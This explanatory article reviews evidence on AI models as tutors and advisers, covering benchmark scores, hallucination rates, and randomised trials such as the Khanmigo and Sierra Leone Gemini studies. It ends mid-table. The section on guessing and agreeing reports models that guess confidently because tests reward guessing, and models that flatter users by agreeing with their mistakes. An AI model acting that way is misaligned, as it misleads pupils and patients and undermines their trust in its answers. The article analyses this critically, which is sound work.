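Subject knowledge is the easiest part of teaching to test, and the best models have more of it than any school needs. One common test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for the strongest high-school students. The leading models were getting nearly full marks on it by the end of 2025. Another, GPQA Diamond, has 198 very hard science questions. Experts with doctorates get 65 per cent, and skilled people from other fields get 34 per cent even when they can use the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, which lists the firm's tests. The best models were scoring above 90 per cent by the end of 2025.

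A tutor also has to work out why a pupil is wrong. Suppose a girl says 0.35 is bigger than 0.4. She may be reading the digits after the point as whole numbers and comparing 35 with 4, or she may have been careless. A good tutor might ask her to compare 0.4 with 0.40. If she says 0.40 is bigger, the tutor has found the misconception.

Researchers test how well a model can diagnose a pupil's mistake by giving it the wrong answer, and sometimes the pupil's working, and comparing its explanation with one from experienced teachers. Some use multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a known misconception. These are easy to mark, but they leave out the follow-up question a human tutor would ask to tell one cause from another.

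The tutor then has to choose what to say. "Write both numbers with two decimal places" leaves the girl something to do, while "0.4 is bigger, because it equals 0.40" gives her the answer. Both replies are correct, so measuring accuracy doesn't show which is better. Researchers instead ask teachers which reply they prefer, or write criteria in the style of HealthBench, such as whether the reply finds the mistake, avoids giving away the answer, and gives the pupil something she can act on.

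*TutorBench* (2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tested 16 models as tutors. Experts prepared 1,490 examples from high-school subjects, in which a model had to explain something to a confused student, comment on a student's work or give a hint. No model scored above 56 per cent, and all met fewer than 60 per cent of the criteria for guiding students and diagnosing their difficulties. *MathTutorBench* (2025), from researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere, found that skill at solving problems did not automatically make a model good at teaching, and that tutoring got harder as conversations grew longer.

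Newer models have since replaced all of these, and they probably do better. The scores also have the same weakness as HealthBench's, because 56 per cent is the share of criteria met, not the share of pupils helped. In real lessons during a British trial, tutors approved about three-quarters of an AI tutor's draft messages with little or no change, which is some evidence that the gap with human tutors is smaller than the scores suggest. But the case that AI matches experts is weaker for teaching than for medicine, where researchers have compared models with professionals directly and on a larger scale.

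### Guessing, wavering and agreeing

The most familiar error is a confident falsehood, which AI researchers call a hallucination. Models hallucinate partly because of how developers train and test them. Many AI tests give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model scores better on average by guessing than by leaving a question blank.

Artificial Analysis tries to measure the habit with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 questions without multiple-choice options, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes. The questions come from fields such as health, law and software engineering, and the firm has removed those that most models could answer. It defines the hallucination rate as

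wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This formula gives the share of guesses among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it isn't an overall error rate. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

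If a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and gets 59 per cent of the rest wrong, it gives about 21 wrong answers and declines or partly answers the other 14. Its overall error rate on the test is then about 21 per cent. The rate would be much lower on everyday questions, because the model would know more of the answers.

A model can give more right answers than its rivals and also more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the firm's list, at 68 per cent. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which, combined with its rate of 11 per cent, implies roughly 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Someone who can ask a doctor might prefer Gemini, because it would more often decline to answer a hard question, which they could then take to the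 doctor. Someone with no other source of advice would get more right answers from Claude, but would have no easy way to spot the wrong ones.

OpenAI's models may be guessing less often. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that in the spring, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy of any model, 57 per cent, and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. OpenAI's own figures are far lower, but they count something different, so they can't be compared directly with that rate. The company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company changed to 2 per cent within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

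It would help if models were less confident when they were wrong. In the Boston study, AMIE's internal confidence estimates rose as each chat went on, but its diagnoses were no better when its confidence was higher. Brodeur and colleagues note that higher confidence doesn't go with better diagnoses among doctors either.

Models may also change their answer when someone rewords the question. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT added typing errors, extra spaces, or hesitant or colourful language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Models became roughly 7 to 9 per cent more likely to tell patients to look after themselves at home. The models were already old at the time, so the figure is out of date, but the method is still good. A test that words each question only one way cannot detect this fault. The people who write with spelling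 mistakes may also be those with the least access to a doctor.

Almost no fault in a tutor is worse than agreeing with a mistaken user, which researchers call sycophancy. If the girl insists that 0.35 is bigger and the tutor gives way, she leaves more certain of her mistake than when she came. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like being agreed with. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering. The same problem arises in medicine, where Brodeur and colleagues observe that a model's advice can become less safe when patients bring in claims they have found online. They add that their own patients probably did this less than they would have at home, because they knew a doctor was watching.

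### Small rates and large numbers

People send ChatGPT billions of messages about health every week, according to OpenAI. If the number is two billion and one reply in a thousand contains a serious error, which would be an excellent rate for any adviser, ChatGPT would still make two million serious errors a week. If one in a hundred of those errors led to a harmful decision, 20,000 people a week would be affected.

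Doctors also make many mistakes. Hardeep Singh, Ashley Meyer and Eric Thomas estimated in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (2014) that about 5 per cent of American adults, or some 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, and that about half of these errors could cause harm. This figure is for patients per year and the example above is for replies, so the two can't be compared directly. A patient may send a chatbot dozens of messages about one illness, and many health questions don't call for a diagnosis. Comparable figures for teachers are hard to find.

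A fair comparison would give models and doctors the same patients' problems and count serious errors in the same way. The tests that come closest, OpenAI's comparison of written replies and the Boston study, suggest that good models are about as reliable as doctors at the parts of the job that can be done by text.

However, the systems' mistakes are distributed differently from doctors'. Two doctors in the same town will often make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch an error in the first. But a million people asking the same model about the same rare drug interaction may all get the same wrong answer, and asking it again may not help. A developer that finds the fault can correct it for everyone at once. OpenAI says that the share of health replies in which its monitoring software flagged a possible factual problem fell by 71 per cent in two months of 2026. The share could have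 fallen from 10 per cent to 2.9, which at two billion replies a week would leave 58 million flagged, or from 1 per cent to 0.29, which would leave 5.8 million.

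## How an AI tutor teaches and what short trials found

An AI tutor usually runs on the same kind of model as a general-purpose chatbot. It differs in the text that developers give the model along with the pupil's words, and in the ordinary software that controls when help appears and which problem comes next.

### From a wrong answer to the next problem

Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl has to solve 5x − 3 = 2x + 9. She subtracts 2x from both sides and correctly gets 3x − 3 = 9. Then she subtracts 3 from the 9 when she should add 3 to both sides, so she writes 3x = 6 and answers x = 2 instead of x = 4.

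If she types the equation and her answer into a general-purpose chatbot, it will probably reply that x is 4 and show every step. The explanation will almost certainly be correct, and she may learn from it. But she may also just copy the 4, and next time ask for the answer before trying the problem. She could ask for hints only, or switch on a study mode if the chatbot has one, but she doesn't have to.

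An AI tutor's software adds hidden instructions to a pupil's answer before passing it to the model. These might tell the model to keep replies short, ask one question at a time and never state the final answer. The software also adds material about the problem. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a tutor on Eedi, a British mathematics platform. Its model received the full question, the pupil's wrong answer, and two explanations of the misconception behind that answer, one written for the pupil and one for a teacher. With this material, the model doesn't have to infer the cause of the mistake.

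The model then writes a hint. It could ask the girl to put 2 back into the equation, which gives 7 on the left and 13 on the right. That would show her that she had made a mistake, but not where. The notes point to the −3, so a better hint would ask what she has to do to 3x − 3 to leave 3x on its own.

Some tutors follow a stricter script. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, describe NUMI, a practice platform that students at the University of Toronto built for their research. If a pupil asks for help before answering, NUMI offers two possible first steps, one of which is a plausible mistake. After a wrong answer, it names the likely misconception and goes through the solution with a question at each step. A separate check looks for pupils who demand the answer or seem distressed. Another scores each draft reply for correctness and usefulness, and the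 software rewrites weak drafts before the pupil sees them.

The girl tries again. If she gets 4, she may have understood, or she may have followed the hint without seeing why it worked. A new equation, such as 6x − 5 = 2x + 7, is a better test, because the same mistake would give her a half instead of 3.

The software also has to set the difficulty of the new equation. The simplest method is a fixed order from easy to hard. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a more ambitious system for a Python programming course. It estimates how well a pupil performs at the start of a topic, how well she could perform after all the available practice, and how fast she improves. It assigns a probability to each of many combinations of these values and updates the probabilities after every problem.

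To simplify, suppose there are only two possibilities, equally likely at first: she learns fast or she learns slowly. Fast learners solve a medium problem at the first serious attempt 60 per cent of the time, and slow learners 20 per cent. If she succeeds, the probability that she is a fast learner rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

The software then simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the sequence that should leave her knowing the most, and gives her its first problem. After she solves it, the software repeats the calculation.

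An LLM supplies much of the evidence for these estimates. It counts a pupil's serious attempts, ignoring edits that only change the spacing, and rates whether the pupil is using the chat to understand the problem or just to get the answer. A common older method records only whether each answer was right. That works badly in programming, because small punctuation errors make most first attempts fail, and the estimates would wrongly show that no one was learning.

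### The Harvard physics experiment

The most striking result in favour of AI tutors comes from an autumn 2023 experiment by Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues. MindShift's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the experiment, which involved fewer than 200 students on an introductory course. One week, some students, chosen at random, learned a topic from an AI tutor in their rooms while the others learned it in class. The next week the groups swapped and learned a new topic. In tests just before and after each session, students gained more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time.

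In this design, called a crossover, every student learned both ways, so the result can't be due to one group being cleverer than the other. The comparison was also demanding because students in Kestin's classes work on problems together and get feedback from him, rather than listening to lectures.

However, "twice as much" refers to the gain. If the average mark rises from 4 to 5 out of 10 in class and from 4 to 6 with the tutor, the tutored students have learned twice as much, but their final mark is only a fifth higher.

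The tests came straight after the sessions, so they don't show what students remembered at the end of term. The final exam couldn't easily have shown it either, because by then every student had used the tutor for one topic and gone to class for the other. The students were also unusually able, and the researchers supervised the sessions over Zoom, so nobody could put off the work or stop working.

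For these two lessons, Kestin gave the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback he planned to give in class, and instructed it to write no more than a few sentences and reveal one step at a time. Somebody would have to do the same for every lesson in a year's course. The experiment can't show which of these choices helped, because tutored students differed from the rest in several other ways, such as working alone.

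Kestin thinks the tutor is best for introducing a topic before class, and he doesn't want it to replace his classes. In early tests with homework, he found it promising for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

### The order of the problems

Chung and colleagues tested the effect of personalising the order of problems. They gave 1,047 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei the same lessons and the same AI tutor, instructed to withhold answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Half the pupils got problems in a fixed order, and the software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. After five months, the pupils took a written exam without devices. Those with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

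The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the true effect could be close to nothing or close to that of a typical human tutor. The analysis also covers only 770 pupils. It excludes those who dropped out or appeared to have cheated, and some whose version of the programme was not comparable. Dropout was similar in the two groups, which makes serious bias less likely.

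Chung and colleagues equate the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling, based on the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that pupils in strong school systems gain in a year. But those yearly gains are for schooling in general, and this exam, like the tests in Bloom's studies, covered only what the course had just taught. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

Both groups completed about the same number of problems. But according to The Hechinger Report, pupils with the personalised order spent about an hour on each of the ten modules, roughly twice as long as the others, or about five extra hours in total. The researchers' analysis suggests that this extra effort explains nearly all of the gain, though they can't be sure because they didn't assign effort at random. Getting teenagers to practise for longer is an achievement, but a school with fixed fifty-minute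 lessons might not see the same benefit.

All the pupils had the AI tutor, so the 0.15 SD measures the value of choosing problems well, not of the tutor itself. The researchers' simulations suggest that reading pupils' chats helps the software choose problems, but the trial had no comparison group using ordinary computer-assisted learning, which doesn't use chats.

### Hints or answers

AI tutors hold back answers on the theory that pupils learn more by working a problem out. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 199 American college students, recruited online and paid $15 each. The students did 13 tasks on the instructional design principle that people learn better from words and pictures than from words alone. After each answer, GPT-5 immediately gave half of the students the correct answer and an explanation.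 It gave the other half encouragement and a hint, and the correct answer only if they went wrong again.

Students who got immediate answers scored 11.24 out of 20 on a test at the end, compared with 10.40 for the others, a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Most designers of AI tutors would predict the opposite result.

The students who got hints first found the feedback more encouraging and felt more independent, though they also reported more mental effort. They made three or more attempts on more of the tasks, and students who often made that many attempts tended to score lower. Cao and colleagues suspect that the repeated attempts were trial and error. The girl with the equation could do the same, trying 3 after learning that 2 was wrong, and then 4.

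However, everyone in this experiment had to submit an answer before getting help, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't require. This may be why the result differs from that of Bastani and colleagues, who found that unrestricted GPT-4 did harm. The experiment therefore supports explaining the answer soon after an attempt, not giving it on demand.

Even that conclusion is tentative. The students practised for only 20 to 40 minutes and then retook the same test they had taken at the start, so their scores may reflect memory more than understanding. Students in the immediate group also got an explanation even when their answer was right, while the others got praise and advice, so part of the gap may come from reading more explanations rather than from the timing.

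### Three right in a row

Pupils can ignore an AI tutor's help even when it is good, so Oreopoulos and colleagues tested whether they would make better use of it if they had to understand the work before moving on. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8, at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one mathematics lesson using the NUMI software. It randomly gave half of them the AI tutor and showed the rest a worked solution after each mistake. Separately, it required half of all the pupils to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A week later, the pupils took a test with two questions on topics they had practised and two on topics they had not.

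The rule nearly doubled the share of pupils who got three in a row right on the first exercise, from about 30 to 58 per cent among those without AI. But neither the rule nor the AI tutor, used alone, improved pupils' results a week later. Some pupils may have got three in a row right by luck or by repeating a method they soon forgot.

Pupils who had both the rule and the AI tutor did better, with 40.2 per cent getting the test question on the first exercise right, against 37.0 per cent of those with the rule alone. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question about an unpractised topic, as one would expect if the gap came from the tutor's teaching. But if the tutor had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. They found no clear gain on a broader measure that compared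 all the practised questions with the unpractised ones.

The effect during the lesson was clearer. After a mistake, pupils under the rule got their next answer right about 40 per cent of the time with AI and 32 per cent without it. Those with AI may have learned more from each question, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next right answer and completed about seven questions in the first exercise, compared with ten for pupils without AI.

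NUMI started its explanations automatically after a mistake. This probably matters, because in the Khanmigo trial, where pupils had to ask for help, Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

### Features that made no difference

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education. They counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence, 42 of them on tools for students. Kestin's experiment is not among them. AI seemed better for learning when students used it to understand new material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. Students often enjoyed learning more when they used AI, but did not learn more.

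The review includes several trials in which a plausible feature made little or no difference to learning.

| Feature | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor offers help unasked instead of waiting for a request | 90 programming students, US | No significant difference |
| AI hints only after the student has written one | 97 graduate students, US | No significant difference on the final test |
| Software decides when the chatbot is available | 105 university students, Spain | Better than unlimited access, but not significantly better than no AI |
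| Chatbot uses pictures as well as text | 124 adults with a biology major | Better than text alone, but not better than searching a textbook |
| Chatbot adds prompts about motivation or study strategies | 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9, Germany | No better than ordinary ChatGPT |

The first two results count against ideas that seemed promising in the larger trials, namely help that arrives unasked and an attempt before any help. But these studies are small, like most in the field. Chung and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 51 earlier experiments with ChatGPT, in which the typical study had about 36 students in each group. Without any adjustment for what students knew beforehand, the margin of error on a comparison of that size is

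1.96 × √(1/36 + 1/36) ≈ 0.46 SD

A small study would usually fail to show a statistically significant benefit from an AI tutor that raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, as much as a typical human tutor does. Small studies that do show a significant benefit tend to exaggerate it, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance in a small sample.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether a tool is designed for education. The tutor that avoided harm in Bastani and colleagues' experiment used guidance from teachers, while the German prompts added advice about studying and left the content unchanged. Kestin also took care over his tutor's notes, which fits this suggestion, though none of these trials varied the notes alone.

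Walker and colleagues also describe the NUMI result as a significant gain, which is more confident than Oreopoulos and colleagues are themselves.

### From a lesson to a school year

Personalised order has the strongest support of these features, because Chung and colleagues tested it over five months and with an unaided exam. But the pupils had volunteered for a course that could help them get into university, so they might have worked harder than most. The evidence is weaker for explaining the answer soon after an attempt, and for combining automatic help with a rule that makes pupils keep going. AI tutors commonly hold back the answer through several rounds of hints, but there is little evidence that this increases learning. The girl who answered 2 would probably do best with a tutor that waited for her attempt, soon explained what to do with the −3, and gave her another equation of the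 right difficulty.

Short trials are better at comparing two tutor designs than at predicting how much either will achieve. If students are excited because a tutor is new, both groups share that excitement, so the difference between them may still be informative. In the pooled analysis that Chung and colleagues cite, 31 of the 44 studies that measured learning lasted eight weeks or less, and the Stanford review found no evidence yet on whether gains last.

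Projecting a year's gain from the NUMI result requires several assumptions. If a tutor made pupils 3.2 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on every topic in a year's course, and they remembered it all until a final test of 40 questions, the average pupil would get about 1.3 more questions right. If the SD on that test was 8 questions, the gain would be 0.16 SD. But pupils would have to keep using the tutor properly after the novelty had worn off, and cover the whole course even though the tutor slowed them down. Oreopoulos and Low found about half this projected gain over two years with a different tutor.

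## AI tutors in ordinary classrooms

Schools used computer-assisted learning for decades before LLMs, usually with gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD in mathematics. Those gains are the natural benchmark for an AI tutor that ordinary pupils use for months or years. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains are larger where the software replaces especially weak teaching. For example, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that an after-school programme with adaptive software in India raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi within four and a half months.

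The trouble with this software is that pupils seldom use it unless someone makes them. Oreopoulos and Low cite an estimate by Eames and colleagues that an hour of practice on Khan Academy, without AI, raises scores by 0.0047 SD. A pupil who practised for half an hour a week over a 36-week school year would gain about

0.0047 × 18 ≈ 0.08 SD

A pupil who practised for three hours in a year, which is closer to what the typical American user does, would gain about 0.01 standard deviations. An AI tutor could improve on this by making each hour more productive or by getting pupils to practise more.

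Good evidence from American schools is recent. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) sorted through more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 tested an AI tool on pupils in American schools. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's November update, by Walker and colleagues, added five studies that did.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

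Oreopoulos and Low believe that their Khanmigo trial is the largest and longest test of an AI tutor in public schools so far. It ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, between 2024 and 2026. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Pupils in those grades spent the sessions on Khan Academy, which used their latest test results to set exercises at the right level, and they could ask Khanmigo for help in a chat window.

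The other grades carried on as before, and in 14 of the 18 schools they used other practice software at least some of the time. The trial therefore compares two kinds of remedial session that differ in more than the use of the AI tutor.

Pupils stopped attending the sessions once they caught up, and by the final term two-fifths of the sample had left. The researchers kept them in the analysis to avoid excluding the pupils the programme had helped most.

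The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.084 SD in the second year, when average practice rose from 5.7 hours a year to 10.8. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the effect grew.

The figure of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation is the second-year result, 0.084 SD, divided by 0.61, because pupils in the chosen grades were enrolled in the sessions for about 61 per cent of their time in the study. This assumes that pupils got no further benefit from the programme after they left. If they did, the effect on those taking part was smaller than 0.14 SD.

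The second-year gain was about 0.008 SD per hour of practice. That is above Eames and colleagues' average for Khan Academy without AI, but below the 0.0086 SD they found in classrooms where practice most reliably led pupils to master new skills. Weaker pupils usually gain less per hour, so Khanmigo may have contributed to a result this near the top of the range, but regular supervised sessions could explain it equally well.

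The test may also overstate the programme's effect. Khan Academy used pupils' scores on the same test to set their exercises that the researchers used to measure progress, so the practice may have suited that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's annual state test, which has no link to the software.

### What pupils typed

For the second year, the researchers matched pupils' messages to records of their exercises. The records cover 563 pupils and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of these pupils, 96 per cent messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

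| What the message contained | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret because a pupil who replies "60" to one of Khanmigo's questions may have thought carefully or guessed. The 14.5 per cent therefore probably understates how much pupils thought. The rarity of the conversations is harder to explain away. Pupils who mastered more skills each week made more progress on the test, but those who chatted more made no extra progress once the researchers accounted for mastered skills. This is only a correlation, since pupils chose how much to chat.

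Until late January 2026, pupils had to click to open the chat. Khan Academy then made it open automatically, and the share of sessions with a message did not detectably change, so the click was probably not the main obstacle. Oreopoulos and Low think that pupils avoided effort, stuck to routine and were reluctant to ask for help. Pupils may also have tried Khanmigo and found it slower than guessing again. One pupil demanded the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question they had already got wrong.

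### Sal Khan's reading

Khan was not surprised by the trial's results. He had already told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students, and he said the trial highlighted "how much motivation matters".

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan still calls the result strong. He prefers the 0.14 SD figure and thinks the lower ones understate the benefit. He points out that the trial compared Khan Academy with other software, as a district needs to do when deciding what to buy, and that learning software rarely helps pupils like those in the trial.

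Those are fair points, but he misdescribes the 0.14 when he writes that the researchers isolated the pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. They did not, and they warn against doing so because the pupils who improve most leave. The 0.14 also measures the whole programme, so it is weak evidence about the AI tutor that Khan promised in his TED talk.

Khan Academy has since redesigned its classroom software so that Khanmigo takes part in practice without pupils having to open it. Its partner districts are using the new version in the 2026–27 school year, after the trial ended. Since pupils ignored a chat window that opened by itself, the new Khanmigo will have to do more than open automatically. The NUMI experiment in the same district, where the AI stepped in after each mistake, is somewhat encouraging, though Oreopoulos and colleagues call its result only suggestive.

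### Eight weeks of Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a shorter time. Google ran the trial in 12 government-supported schools in the Port Loko district of Sierra Leone with Fab AI, an organisation that works on educational technology for the children who are learning least. The Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm helped to pay for it. The trial included 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the other classes had their usual lessons. The pupils used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which leads them through a problem with questions.

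The teacher began each Gemini lesson by introducing the topic. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, starting from a prompt the teacher had written. One typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles at the next lesson. The class then discussed what it had learned, and the teacher summed up. All the teachers, including those whose classes did not use Gemini, had the same day of training beforehand, so the training alone cannot explain the result.

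Classes with Gemini scored 0.258 SD higher at the end (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). The low end of that range is almost no effect, and the high end is more than most human tutoring achieves. The estimate adjusts for the Gemini classes having started slightly behind. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.216 SD and is no longer statistically significant.

Google has an interest in the result, but it registered its analysis plan before the trial and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. The firm scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics taught during the trial, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and earlier grades.

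Pupils also used the tool far more than Google expected. Google had asked for 12 hours of use, which 69 per cent of pupils reached, and the average was about 15 hours. It estimates the effect of completing 12 hours at 0.38 SD. About 97 per cent of messages were about mathematics. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted the answer made up a quarter of messages in the first week, but only 5 per cent over the whole trial.

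The gain came entirely from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Grade 8 covers the grade 7 topics again in more depth, so Gemini may work better for pupils who have already met the material. However, the trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, too few to be sure.

Google equates the overall gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra learning. This conversion implies that a typical pupil in a poorer country gains only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. The comparison classes' results are consistent with such slow progress, since their average score barely changed between the two tests. The conversion may be accurate, but the number of years depends on how little pupils learn in ordinary lessons as well as how much they learned with Gemini.

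The schools also had help that most would lack. Each had a monitor throughout the trial who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems, and teachers still complained of power cuts and a poor connection. Pupils used Google's Pro models, which Google no longer lists for free users. The trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from the effects of the tablets, the pair work or the structure of the lessons, and Google says the teachers' contribution was as essential as the software.

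### After school in Nigeria, by WhatsApp in Ghana

A World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, tested a similar approach with an older model. In June and July 2024, pupils in their first year of senior secondary school, typically aged 15, stayed after school twice a week to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs in computer rooms, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the pupils on task. De Simone and colleagues invited all the first-year pupils at nine schools and randomly chose who got a place from the roughly half who were interested.

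After six weeks, the pupils with places scored about 0.24 SD higher in English than the other pupils. The abstract's figure of 0.31 SD is for a test that also included questions about AI and digital technology, which the other pupils had less reason to know about. More impressively, the pupils with places scored 0.21 SD higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work and was independent of the researchers.

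The programme offered 18 hours of extra English, and the comparison pupils got nothing in its place. The same time with a teacher and a textbook might also have raised scores. Only 64 per cent of pupils with places and 50 per cent of the others took the final test. If keener pupils were more likely to take it, and more so in one group than in the other, the groups being compared were no longer similar. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, and it remained positive. Without one large school, however, the headline effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

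They also project that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. The top of that range is higher than Bloom's two sigma. The projection extends a straight line from six weeks to 36, which assumes that pupils learn as much from later sessions as from early ones. Oreopoulos and Low's evidence does not support that assumption, because pupils in their second year with Khanmigo seemed to gain less than newcomers.

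Pupils in Ghana used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp on a basic phone with a slow connection. It has more than 500 short lessons, and gives a hint and then a worked solution when a pupil is stuck. LLMs help it interpret what pupils type, but much of its teaching follows a set course, so it is partly a new form of computer-assisted learning. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods, and six to go without it. Between February and August 2023, pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test and the others by 2.1, a difference the researchers put at 0.36 SD.

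This is the biggest effect of any of these trials and the least secure. The researchers randomised 11 schools but analysed the results as if they had randomised 477 pupils. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress lay between schools. With about 43 pupils per school, the margin of error would be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 42 × 0.1) ≈ 2.3

The margin of error would rise from about 1.2 questions to 2.7, and the confidence interval around the three-question difference would only just exclude zero. A quarter of the pupils missed the final test (30 per cent of those with Rori and 20 per cent of the rest). All grades took the same test, on material from grades 3 to 5, so the older pupils had little room to improve and the result is not evidence about harder topics.

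Rising Academies, which built Rori, also runs the schools. Researchers have since piloted Rori in other private schools and in government schools, as outlined in J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings*. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes the next step, a trial in 45 schools with about 8,100 pupils. The trial will randomise classes within schools, which should give a much more precise estimate of Rori's effect.

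### Minutes a week

Even when schools schedule time for an AI tutor, children may not use it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI reading tutor with 355 children in first to fifth grade in two American school districts. The children were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week, after school in one district and during the school day in the other. The supplier recommended at least 30 minutes of use a week.

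Among children who worked without a helper, about two in five in one district and nearly half in the other never used the tutor. Average use was 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second. Those who logged on spent about 13 minutes a session after school and 26 in class. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that this was probably enough to do some good. But they used the tutor in only four or five weeks of programmes that lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

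The researchers tested whether a person could get children to use the AI more. They randomly assigned some children a helper who encouraged them and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading. Helpers raised use by one minute a week in the district where they were after-school staff and by four minutes a week in the district where they were older pupils, even though they spent part of each session talking to the children. Reading scores did not improve, which is unsurprising after less than two extra hours of practice. Every child had access to the AI, so the trial did not test whether it teaches reading well.

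In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, one of Robinson's co-authors, said that no solid research showed AI tutoring could work at scale in the United States, and that researchers' biggest finding was very low take-up. Mark Angel, who heads the company behind the reading tutor Amira, replied that independent teams had tested his product many times and consistently found benefits.

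Engagement results were more hopeful in a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could write on a virtual whiteboard or talk to a cartoon version of their teacher, in English, Spanish or six other languages. Half the pupils did at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who did fewer or none.

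The study did not randomly assign pupils to heavy or light use, so the heavier users may simply have been keener on mathematics. Two problems a week is also a low threshold. Only 6 per cent of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, close to the usual 5 per cent for learning software. Jing Liu, who led the study, released it alongside *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a randomised trial in which an AI tutor lowered university students' grades.

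### Why the results differ

The four trials that compared pupils with and without a tutor ended with effects between 0.08 and 0.36 SD.

| Trial | What the other pupils did | Use of the tutor or its software | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
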